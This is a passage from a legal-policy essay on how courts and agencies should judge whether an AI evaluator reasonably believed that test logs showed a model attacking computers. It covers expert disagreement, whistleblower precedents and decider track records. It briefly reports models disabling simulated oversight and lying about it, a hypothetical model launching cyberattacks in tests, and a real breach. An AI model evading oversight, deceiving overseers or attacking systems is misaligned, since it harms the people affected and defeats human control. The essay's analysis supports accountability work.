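Surveys often mix these disputes together. In Field's sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is coherent because a person can think a risk is exaggerated but still large enough to warrant concern.

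An adjudicator should therefore find out what each reviewer disputed before counting how many are on each side. If two of the three skeptics meant that the risk was acceptable, their disagreement would be poor evidence that the evaluator had misread the logs.

### When disagreement defeats the claim

The rule least favorable to employees comes from John White's dispute with the Air Force over its standards for colleges. In 2004 the Federal Circuit held that a lawful policy counts as gross mismanagement only if the agency's error is "not debatable among reasonable people". White could not meet this test. An Air Force report had criticized the standards, but its author conceded that reasonable education experts could disagree about them, and White's lawyer conceded much the same at oral argument.

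The court required White to show broad agreement that the policy was a mistake, but not that everyone opposed it. An agency can't prove that a policy is debatable just by pointing to the official who adopted it, because "[n]ot every policy-maker is necessarily a reasonable person." This standard does not apply to an employee who reports a violation of a statute or regulation. The employee's belief that a violation occurred can be reasonable even if lawyers could argue about it.

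White's opinion of the standards may have been entirely reasonable. He lost because the court took "gross mismanagement" to mean a policy that was wrong beyond reasonable debate. He needed reasonable grounds to believe the policy met that definition, which was nearly impossible because experts disagreed about it.

The Merit Systems Protection Board later applied the same rule to a warning of danger. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that her force had too few officers to protect the public properly. The Interior Department removed her the following year. The Board called her complaint a policy disagreement on which reasonable minds might differ, and held that the law did not protect it.

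The Federal Circuit rejected this reasoning in *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008), holding that White's case "concerned only gross mismanagement, not a danger to public health or safety." Every police budget trades some risks against others, so almost any warning about police numbers is also a criticism of policy. The Board had to consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

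When the case returned to the Federal Circuit two years later, the court held in *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2010) that at least one of Chambers's statements was protected. She had said that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. Although the court applied the disinterested-observer test, it wrote that her expertise in public safety supported the reasonableness of her belief. Expertise can therefore help an employee under that test as well as hurt her. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered the department to cancel her removal.

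So White's rule doesn't cover warnings of danger, and a court that used federal employment law to interpret SB 53 should not apply that rule to the evaluator. Her employer could still use the disagreement in two other ways.

An employer can argue that the harm is unlikely. The 2008 opinion denies protection if harm could result only "under speculative or improbable conditions", and an employer can describe almost any disputed AI risk in those words. Chambers had an easier case because the accidents had already happened. A better precedent for the evaluator is *Braga v. Department of the Army*, which the 2010 opinion cites with approval. A designer of body armor complained that real mines were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design for. Like the evaluator, he was worried that a specification did not match real conditions. The Board protected his warning, although it was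 about what would happen to soldiers who relied on the armor.

The federal AI bill also leaves an opening, because it requires the evaluator to reasonably believe that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to a danger. That resembles a complaint about management, so a company could ask the court to borrow White's rule and hold that a response is inappropriate only if no reasonable manager could defend it. With three of five reviewers on its side, the company would easily win that argument. Congress could prevent this by protecting reports of the danger itself.

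### When a respectable minority is enough

English negligence law assumes that competent professionals will often disagree. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), John Bolam broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy at a psychiatric hospital. His doctors had given him no relaxant drug and had not held him down. Medical opinion was divided on both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that "a responsible body of medical men skilled in that particular art" accepts as proper. The jury found for the hospital.

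The body of experts who support a practice can be small and need not be a majority. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted the practice of about 11 spinal specialists, although more than 1,000 surgeons operated in the wider field.

A profession might protect its members by finding a few colleagues to defend whatever they did. The House of Lords addressed this danger in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy, Patrick Bolitho, suffered brain damage after his breathing failed in hospital and no doctor came. The case depended on whether a competent doctor who had come would have put a tube into his airway. Five experts said yes and three said no. The Lords held that a judge can reject expert opinion that doesn't withstand logical analysis, and should check whether the experts have weighed the risks and benefits. They found the three experts'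 view defensible, so the hospital won.

These cases are only an analogy, because the doctors were defending themselves against a claim that they had injured a patient, whereas the evaluator is asking for protection after giving a warning. But the court must similarly decide whether a professional judgment fell within the range open to competent people. If anything, leniency is easier to justify for the evaluator, because a doctor's mistake can kill someone, while hers would probably lead to an investigation and some embarrassment for the company.

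British courts have also recognized that professional opinion should not settle how much risk is acceptable. Although doctors know more than patients about how likely an injury is, patients have to live with it. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told a diabetic woman about a risk of complications during a vaginal birth. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about material risks, even if other doctors would not have mentioned them.

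### When the more convincing expert wins

In most American civil trials, jurors hear experts from both sides, and judges routinely tell them that they can accept or reject an expert's opinion and give it whatever weight they think it deserves. This works when the jury has to decide who is right, for example about whether a drug caused an illness.

Backing the more convincing expert works badly when the question is whether a belief was reasonable. Suppose an adjudicator hears both experts and puts the chance that the six runs were real attacks at 30%. If she backs the more convincing expert, the evaluator loses. But a 30% chance that an unreleased model attacks other people's computers is alarming, and a sensible person could easily think the risk was material. An adjudicator who rules against the evaluator because the fault seems more likely makes the same mistake as the judge in *Drake*,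 who wanted proof that the officials at the party were drunk.

The trial judge in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1984) preferred the patient's experts to the doctors' experts. The House of Lords held that this preference did not make the doctors negligent, because a respectable body of opinion also supported the doctors.

An adjudicator sometimes has to choose between experts. If the company's expert says the evaluator could have repeated the runs in an afternoon and hers says it would have taken six weeks, the adjudicator has to decide which is true. The federal bill also protects information about an actual AI violation, whatever the employee's grounds, so an evaluator who relied on that wording would have to prove that the danger was real. On other questions, the adjudicator can find both experts credible and still rule for the employee.

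### When the agency's experts prevail

American courts often defer to the agency that made a decision instead of choosing between scientists. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), opponents of a dam on Elk Creek in Oregon pointed to new evidence, including a memo from state biologists, that the dam would harm fish more than expected. The Army Corps of Engineers' experts disagreed, and the Corps refused to write another supplement to its environmental study. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal, holding that an agency may rely on its own qualified experts "even if, as an original matter, a court might find contrary views more persuasive." Courts must still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave reasons.

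Two recent Supreme Court rulings show how much of this deference remains. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, but it did not end deference to agencies on facts. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental study for a railroad in Utah, the Court criticized judges for second-guessing agencies and called for substantial deference to the agencies' technical and predictive judgments.

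An appeals court reviewing a Labor Department decision under the federal AI bill would decide for itself what "reasonably believes" means, including whether the phrase requires that a peer *could* have shared the belief or that a peer *would* have. It would accept the department's findings about what the logs contained if substantial evidence supported them. That deference is based on the administrative law judge having heard the witnesses and has little to do with expertise in AI, which the department doesn't claim to have.

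*Marsh* would not make CAISI's opinion decisive in the evaluator's case, because an ALJ or jury hearing a retaliation claim is not reviewing a decision by CAISI. If CAISI's engineers had tested the model and seen no attack, their finding would be evidence about the model, perhaps strong evidence. But an employee can reasonably believe that an agency's reasonable conclusion is wrong. The administrative judge in Curtis Overall's case accepted his account of the broken screws even though the NRC had approved the equipment.

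*Marsh* would apply if the evaluator sued a regulator for refusing to act on her warning. She would probably lose that suit, but she should still be able to win her claim against the company.

### The six runs under each rule

In the invented case, two reviewers share the evaluator's alarm and three blame the test environment. The table shows how this split would be treated under each rule if the only issue were whether she could reasonably believe the attacks were genuine.

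| Rule | Result with two of five on her side | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement defeats the claim | She loses | Broad agreement that the attacks were genuine |
| A respectable minority is enough | She probably wins | Proof that she and the two reviewers ignored the explanation of a broken environment |
| The more convincing expert wins | She loses if the adjudicator thinks a fault is more likely | A better expert, or a successful repeat of the runs |
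| The agency's experts prevail | It depends on what the agency finds | A different finding |

Changing the number of reviewers affects the outcome differently under each rule. If four of the five had shared her alarm, she might win even under White's rule, since the court required only broad agreement. The company could then ask four members of its product team to look at the logs. If they all blamed the environment, the split would be four to five, and she would lose even though the logs were the same.

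Where the support of a respectable minority of experts is enough to make a concern reasonable, a company doesn't help its case by adding reviewers. If two colleagues share an employee's concern, their reasons are as good in a group of nine as in a group of five. The company would have to find a flaw in those reasons.

White's rule would protect the evaluator only when nearly everyone at the company who had studied the runs agreed with her, and in that case the company would be much more likely to fix the problem without her. It would not protect an employee whose colleagues were divided, which is when outside scrutiny of the model would be most useful.

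If adjudicators had to defer to expert agencies, the evaluator's protection would depend on an institution she does not control. If CAISI ran 200 tests and saw no attack, she would lose, even if CAISI had run too few tests to see one. If CAISI never examined the model, the adjudicator would have to use one of the other rules.

Her two colleagues do not help her meet SB 53's requirement about the scale of the harm, because nobody asked the reviewers how much harm an attack might do. Even under the respectable-minority rule, she could win the argument about the logs and still lose the case if she found no competent support for her view of the harm.

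That support should be for the reasoning that links these logs to that harm. An adjudicator could apply the *Bolitho* check by asking whether the specialist who gave the support had considered the obvious reasons the attack might fail.

Under the federal bill, an adjudicator would also have to decide whether the company responded appropriately. An adjudicator who looked for a respectable minority would ask whether any competent safety manager would have considered the review inadequate unless the runs were repeated. Some surely would, and the evaluator should call one as a witness.

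### Why disagreement should count for the employee

Suppose the legal test is only whether a reasonable person *could* have shared the evaluator's belief. If two competent evaluators did share it on the same facts, for reasons that hold up under examination, the belief seems to meet that test. The three skeptics' disagreement shows only that a different belief was also reasonable.

The argument holds only if the two colleagues saw roughly the same evidence she did, were competent to interpret it, and came to share her belief by thinking about that evidence. A colleague who told her that the logs were "a bit worrying" has not agreed that there is a catastrophic risk. The Federal Circuit was right in 1999 to reject shared opinion as sufficient, because colleagues can agree out of a shared grievance.

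The skeptics' arguments still matter. If one of them had pointed out that all six runs happened on the same faulty server, the evaluator and the two colleagues who agreed with her would need an answer. If none of them had one, their agreement would be worth very little.

### Whether any alarm can find an expert

Employers will reply that this makes the test useless, because somebody with a doctorate will support almost any alarm about AI. The survey figures suggest they are partly right. A lawyer who approached ten researchers at random from a population like AI Impacts' respondents would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one who put the risk of extinction or permanent loss of power at 25% or more. The company's lawyer would have an even better chance of finding one who put it below 10%. An adjudicator can therefore infer very little from the mere fact that each side has found an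 expert.

But the evaluator's two supporters were among the five people who reviewed the results before anyone was dismissed, so she did not go looking for them. If only 5% of competent evaluators would share her reading, the chance that at least two of five reviewers would share it is about 2%, assuming the company chose them without regard to their opinions and they made up their minds separately. A lawyer who could approach 60 evaluators would have about an 81% chance of finding at least two. The same number of supporters can therefore be good or bad evidence, depending on how they came to be involved.

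Real reviewers may not be independent. If the two supporters had lunch with the evaluator every day and adopted her view before opening the logs, the 2% figure would be far too low. The adjudicator should look at what they wrote before they talked to each other, and should do the same for the skeptics, who may have known which answer their manager wanted.

An expert's general view of AI should carry little weight in either direction. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton telling the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate," though he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. His opinion makes it harder for the company to dismiss anyone who worries about catastrophe as a crank, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether six particular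 logs record attacks or a broken test environment.

A *Bolitho*-style check on the reasoning and a trial judge's power to exclude unreliable experts should defeat most baseless alarms, but some will succeed. A company may then have to keep an employee who reported a danger that most specialists considered imaginary. That is a real burden, but the company is only barred from punishing her for the report. It can still ignore her advice, publish its answer and release the model.

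### What the employee could have known at the time

Whichever rule an adjudicator uses, the relevant disagreement is the one that existed when the employee spoke. White pointed out that the Air Force revised its standards after his protest and dropped them by 1996, but the Federal Circuit held that this did not show the standards were an indefensible mistake in 1992. By the same logic, if a company dismisses an evaluator and later quietly rebuilds its test environment or withdraws the model, that does not prove her right or wrong.

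People find it very difficult to judge a decision without being influenced by its outcome. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should take precautions against a flood. They told others that a flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent. About three quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precautions, but most of the second group thought the city negligent for not taking them. An instruction designed to counteract hindsight made no significant difference.

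This suggests that telling adjudicators to ignore later events will not be enough. They also need evidence from the time, such as the reviewers' first notes, the evaluator's messages and whatever the company had published about similar results.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face makes the date of a report particularly important. If the evaluator had gone to the attorney general in March 2026, she could have supported the plausibility of her reading with laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues had just described, in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. The company could have cited their view that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. That would not have fully answered her concern, because they were discussing scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and SB 53 also covers a cyberattack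 that people could stop.

She could not have cited the Hugging Face breach because it had not happened yet. An adjudicator who hears her case in 2027 will know about it and may think her alarm was obviously justified. That would be hindsight too, even though it favors the employee.

An evaluator who reported the same six runs in November 2026 would have a better case. Suppose, for illustration, that logs like hers are four times as likely if the attacks are genuine as if the environment is broken. If a careful evaluator in March thought that 10% of such alarms were genuine before she read the logs, she should have put the chance of a genuine attack at about 31% afterwards, which is a serious possibility. If the summer's events had raised her starting estimate to 30%, she should have put it at about 63% after reading the same logs, making an attack the more likely explanation.

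The breach helps most with the argument about what a test implies. After July, skeptics could no longer safely assume that models attack things in laboratories but do not get out of them, and some well-known researchers had become more worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported in September that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

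The breach is much weaker evidence about the measurement. The fact that one company's model attacked a real system does not show that another company's test environment was working properly, or that an attack would cause harm on the scale that SB 53 requires.

Employees who report later are also held to a higher standard. After July 2026, any competent evaluator knew that a test environment might not be sealed, and would probably check whether the six runs had reached a real network. If the evaluator could have checked this in the company's records and didn't, her November report could be weaker on that point than the same report would have been in March.

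## Competence, independence and delay in each decider's record

People who prefer one decider to another usually say that it understands technical evidence better, is harder to pressure, or decides faster. The records available for checking these claims come from fraud, aviation, nuclear and government cases, not from AI.

### What judges know about science

Under *Daubert*, a trial judge has to decide whether an expert's method is sound. Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 400 US state judges for *Asking the gatekeepers* (2001). The judges overwhelmingly supported their role in keeping unreliable science out of court. But only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be one that a test could prove wrong, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. The evaluator's expert would rely on both ideas to defend an analysis of the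 six runs.

The survey probably understates judges' competence in court. A judge who can't explain falsifiability to a telephone interviewer may still understand it after reading briefs from both sides. The answers are also 25 years old, and they come only from state court judges, so they are a better guide to a case under SB 53 than to one before a federal judge or an ALJ.

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey nationally, though Garrett and colleagues later surveyed judges across the country about education in forensic science. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA evidence, cites their results as a reason to expand judges' scientific training. An older experiment is more informative. In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) asked 144 Florida judges whether they would admit a study, and the judges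 were about as willing to admit a flawed study as a sound one.

Mock jurors have had similar trouble with confounds, so judges and juries may differ little in competence. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, warn that judges may fail to tell sound testimony from unsound, and that both judges and jurors may struggle to resolve conflicts between experts. If they are right, a judge who excludes the evaluator's expert for fear that the jury will misjudge the testimony may be misjudging it himself.

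CAISI's engineers would be better at judging the science. But whoever decides a retaliation claim also has to apply employment law, and even an agency that does this every day can get it wrong.

### How often employees win

Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examines more than 700 decisions by OSHA and Labor Department administrative law judges (ALJs) in the early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. OSHA found for 13 of the 361 employees whose complaints it decided. ALJs decided 93 cases and found for six employees.

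The rate at which OSHA found for employees did not improve. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) obtained agency data showing 21 findings for employees and 1,211 dismissals from 2002 to May 2011. A more recent OSHA table covers fiscal years 2018 to 2023 but leaves out complaints that employees settled, withdrew or took to court.

| Decider and type of claim | Period | Decided | Employee won | Source |
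|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA, Sarbanes-Oxley | Complaints filed August 2002 to July 2005 | 361 | 13 (3.6%) | Moberly |
| OSHA, Sarbanes-Oxley | 2002 to May 2011 | 1,232 | 21 (1.7%) | Center for Public Integrity |
| OSHA, Sarbanes-Oxley | Fiscal 2018 to 2023 | 475 | 9 (1.9%) | OSHA |
| OSHA, aviation | Fiscal 2018 to 2023 | 343 | 13 (3.8%) | OSHA |
| OSHA, nuclear | Fiscal 2018 to 2023 | 93 | 2 (2.2%) | OSHA |
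| ALJs, Sarbanes-Oxley | Decisions to June 2006 | 93 | 6 (6.5%) | Moberly |

The aviation row is the most relevant to the federal AI bill, which copies the aviation procedure. The aviation rate has more than halved since fiscal 2003 to 2005, when Moberly put it at 9.8%. People outside the department can't easily check the latest trend, because in May 2026 OSHA's statistics page still listed 2023 as its most recent year.

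Juries are harder to assess because there doesn't seem to be a sound count of their verdicts in whistleblower cases. Moberly cites federal court data in which employees won 13% of the employment cases that were filed between 1979 and 2000 and ended in a decision. But these were largely discrimination cases, and the figure mixes jury verdicts with rulings by judges. Famous wins, such as that of the toxicologist Myron Mehlman, don't show how often juries side with whistleblowers, because few people hear about the losses.

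### Why losing doesn't prove the decider wrong

Moberly's data suggest that officials call reasonable warnings unreasonable less often than the table might imply. OSHA gave an identifiable reason in 324 of its decisions for employers, and it said that the employee lacked a reasonable belief in only 18 of them (5.6%). ALJs said so in 12 of 83 (14.5%). Some of these employees would have lost anyway, since a decision could rest on several grounds.

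Other obstacles mattered more. About a third of the employees who lost before an ALJ had missed the 90-day deadline. Others worked for a private subsidiary or contractor of a public company, and ALJs held that the law did not cover those employers. If the evaluator lost for one of these reasons, no one could tell from the ruling whether she had read the logs sensibly.

Settlements also distort the rate. Suppose 100 employees complain, 30 of them have good claims, and employers settle 25 of the good ones. A decider who judged the remaining 75 cases correctly would find for five employees, or 6.7%, which is close to the ALJs' actual rate. In fiscal 2023 OSHA recorded 868 settlements among 3,649 outcomes, compared with 23 findings for employees. OSHA counts a settlement as a positive outcome for the employee. Some surely are, but others are small payments to end weak claims. Moberly asked the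 Labor Department for the settlement amounts and had not received them when he published.

One of his results does suggest error by OSHA. In cases where OSHA reached the question of whether the report had led to the punishment, employees won 10.7% of the time (apparently 13 of 121 cases, based on his other figures). Before ALJs they won 55.6% (apparently five of nine). Moberly thinks OSHA misapplied a burden of proof that Congress had designed to favor employees, partly because of OSHA's regulations and tight budget. Nine cases are very few, and employees with stronger claims may have been more likely to continue to an ALJ. Still, this is some evidence that ALJs apply the law more accurately than OSHA's investigators do.

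The record is weaker evidence that administrative law judges handle experts well, because they held factual hearings in only 26 of the 93 cases they decided. These rulings predate the Administrative Review Board's decision in *Sylvester*, but an evaluator still should not assume her expert will get to testify.

The Federal Circuit had an even worse reputation among whistleblowers. The Government Accountability Project counted only three wins for employees on the merits in more than 200 cases between 1994 and 2012. The count comes from an advocacy group, and on its own it has the same weakness as any other win rate. But the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* notes that the 2012 Act overturned precedents that had narrowed employees' protection, which is separate evidence that the court had gone wrong. Congress also let employees appeal to other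 circuits, at first for two years and since 2018 permanently.

### One disclosure in 94

The Office of Special Counsel's referral rate is the share of employee disclosures that it orders an agency to investigate. It is not a win rate, because the office does not decide lawsuits. In fiscal 2025, the office opened 2,535 disclosure cases and closed 2,609, according to its own figures, reported in FEDmanager's *Hatch Act Cases Against Former Feds Resume*. It referred 27 for investigation, or 1.1% of those it opened, according to POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*.

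POGO, a government watchdog group, took that number from a law firm's analysis of the office's data. The firm's press release, *Federal Whistleblower Oversight Has Functionally Collapsed, New 14-Year Data Analysis Reveals* (Law Office of Justin Schnitzer, 2026), describes an 88% collapse since 2018. The firm works in federal employment law, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the figure of 2,535 matches the office's own count.

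A low referral rate doesn't prove that the office is rejecting good disclosures. Some employees send it personal grievances or matters outside its powers, and it can informally pass other disclosures to an agency's inspector general. The rate also mixes fiscal years, because the office may decide in October on a disclosure that arrived in September.

An increase in weak disclosures could also explain the falling percentage. PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, notes that disclosures had already risen from 906 in fiscal 2012 to 1,757 in fiscal 2024. But more weak disclosures wouldn't reduce the number of good ones, and 27 referrals is very few for a civilian workforce of about two million. The office may be overwhelmed. In fiscal 2025 it had about 123 staff and received 9,820 new cases of all kinds, or about 80 per employee.

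### Whom the President can remove

The Merit Systems Protection Board normally has three members and needs two to decide an appeal. It lacked a quorum from January 2017 until March 2022, and for the last three of those years it had no members. Its administrative judges kept issuing initial decisions, but appeals to the members had to wait, and about 3,800 cases piled up. The White House and the Senate caused this backlog by leaving seats empty, without firing anyone.

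In February 2025 President Trump removed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, and a Board member, Cathy Harris. Another seat was already vacant, so her removal left the Board without a quorum for most of that spring and summer, until a new member arrived in October. Jamieson Greer, who is also the US Trade Representative, became Acting Special Counsel in March 2025 and still held the post when the office published its annual report in May 2026.

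PEER argues that the removals compromised these agencies. POGO gives the example of the Special Counsel's office, which dropped its earlier legal position and argued that agencies could fire probationary employees "with very limited restrictions". This shows that a federal employee's protection can shrink without any change in the statute, though it doesn't prove that politics influenced the office's decision on any particular disclosure.

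Dellinger and Harris both challenged their removals under laws that let the President remove them only for cause. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not give members of the Federal Trade Commission this protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court treated an agency's in-house adjudication as executive power, which the President must be able to control. The President can now probably remove members of dozens of similar bodies without cause. The Merit Systems Protection Board is very likely one of these bodies, because its main job is deciding employees' appeals.

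The Court did not decide whether ALJs can keep their own protection from removal. By statute, an agency can remove an ALJ only for good cause, and the Merit Systems Protection Board decides whether good cause exists. The Ninth Circuit had upheld such rules for Labor Department ALJs in *Decker Coal v. Pehringer* (2021), but the Fifth Circuit had struck them down for the SEC's ALJs in *Jarkesy v. SEC* (2022). The Justice Department stopped defending the protection in February 2025. Three days after *Slaughter*, the Congressional Research Service said only that the ruling might have implications for ALJs.

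Even if the protection survives, it may not help much, because an ALJ who angered the White House would depend on a Board whose members the President could replace. In the evaluator's case, the White House could also interfere more simply, without removing the ALJ, because the Administrative Review Board's decisions can be reviewed by the Secretary of Labor, whom the President can fire at will.

Independence is an advantage of going to court. Federal trial judges have life tenure, and jurors' service ends with the verdict. California's trial judges face election every six years, but the governor can't dismiss one for ruling against an AI company. An AI safety institute would be vulnerable to pressure from the government and the developers.

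### Seven years without a ruling

John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, complained to the Labor Department in January 2017 that Boeing had retaliated against him for raising safety problems. Under the aviation procedure he used, OSHA is supposed to finish investigating in 60 days. Wilson and colleagues write that the investigation of his complaint took nearly four years.

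OSHA dismissed the complaint, and Barnett asked for a hearing. Another three years passed before lawyers took his deposition. He died by suicide in March 2024, before he had finished testifying and before an administrative law judge had decided whether Boeing retaliated.

Wilson and colleagues use his case to argue that OSHA is too slow, but one case can't show what is typical. Michael Harding, the aircraft inspector, had his hearing less than two months after he asked for one. OSHA's published tables give the outcomes of cases but not how long they took. They show that OSHA received 18,160 cases in fiscal 2018 to 2023 and completed 18,717, so its backlog shrank over that period.

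OSHA's backlog of whistleblower cases has probably stopped shrinking. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, a post by a law firm that advises employers, reports that OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. OSHA opened 3,243 cases in fiscal 2023 and 3,352 in 2025, so new cases per employee rose from about 22 to 29.

The Labor Department also wants to move all retaliation claims except those under the main workplace safety law to a new Office of Civil Rights. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* lists Sarbanes-Oxley among the laws whose claims would move out of OSHA. Claims under the AI bill would presumably go to the new office too. The office would get 38 of the 114 staff and about 30% of the complaints, or roughly 26 a year for each staff member, so the move alone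 would not overload it. But a worker whose complaint fell under two laws might have to deal with two offices, and it is unclear how they would share the work.

The evaluator could take the case to federal court after 180 days, but it may still take years. More than four years after Walter Tamosaitis lost his place on the Hanford project, an appeals court was still deciding whether he could have a jury trial.

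Screening is much faster, at least at first. According to Federal News Network's *Office of Special Counsel has ‘growing staffing concerns’ amid record caseload*, the Special Counsel reported meeting the 45-day limit in 99% of cases in fiscal 2024. The figure measures only speed, and a screener can meet any deadline by rejecting cases. The agencies that investigate are less punctual. FEDweek counted eight reports each from Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs on the Special Counsel's first published list of 39 agency reports that had missed the 60-day deadline.

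### What happens to the model in the meantime

Barnett complained before OpenAI had released its first GPT model, and by the time he died, GPT-4 was a year old. AI capabilities can change much faster than that. Wilson and colleagues point out that in November 2024 one OpenAI model could solve 1% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and that a month later a newer one could solve 25%.

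If the evaluator's case took even half as long as Barnett's, the company would probably have retired the model before the ruling. The delay shouldn't change whether her belief was reasonable, but it would make that harder to judge. The company might have rebuilt the test environment and lost the old version, and the five reviewers might work for five different employers. An early order to preserve the logs, the environment and a copy of the model would solve much of this, but it would not help anyone who used the model while the case was pending.

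### What would show who errs less

The FAA upheld some of Barnett's concerns in 2017, when it found that the factory had lost track of at least 53 parts that did not meet specifications. OSHA dismissed his retaliation complaint three years later. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since Boeing could have had a substandard factory without retaliating against him. But a researcher could get better evidence by matching many regulators' findings to earlier rulings, to see how often each decider had called a belief unreasonable when the hazard later turned out to be real.

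A researcher would struggle to find enough cases. OSHA dismissed 421 aviation and nuclear complaints in fiscal 2018 to 2023. If it relied on reasonable belief as rarely as in Moberly's data, only about 23 of those dismissals would be useful. The researcher would also need decades of decisions by administrative law judges, and would have to read the evidence of what each employee knew at the time. The count would have to include the opposite mistake, in which a decider protects an employee who was only guessing.

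The best test of the Special Counsel would be a random audit of the disclosures it rejects, but the audit would have to be large. If investigators looked into 300 of the roughly 2,500 disclosures that the office did not refer in fiscal 2025 and found no wrongdoing, the true rate of wrongdoing could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. That would mean about 25 missed cases, nearly as many as the office referred.

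An experiment could compare the deciders directly. Researchers would assemble files like the evaluator's, containing the logs and the reviewers' first notes but nothing written after the report. They would ask a large group of outside evaluators whether each employee's alarm was reasonable, then give the same files to ALJs, trial judges, mock juries and agency specialists. A good decider would protect employees whose reasoning a fair number of evaluators accepted and reject the claims of those whose reasoning almost none accepted. Unlike a study of old rulings, the experiment could include CAISI's engineers, who have never had a retaliation claim to decide.
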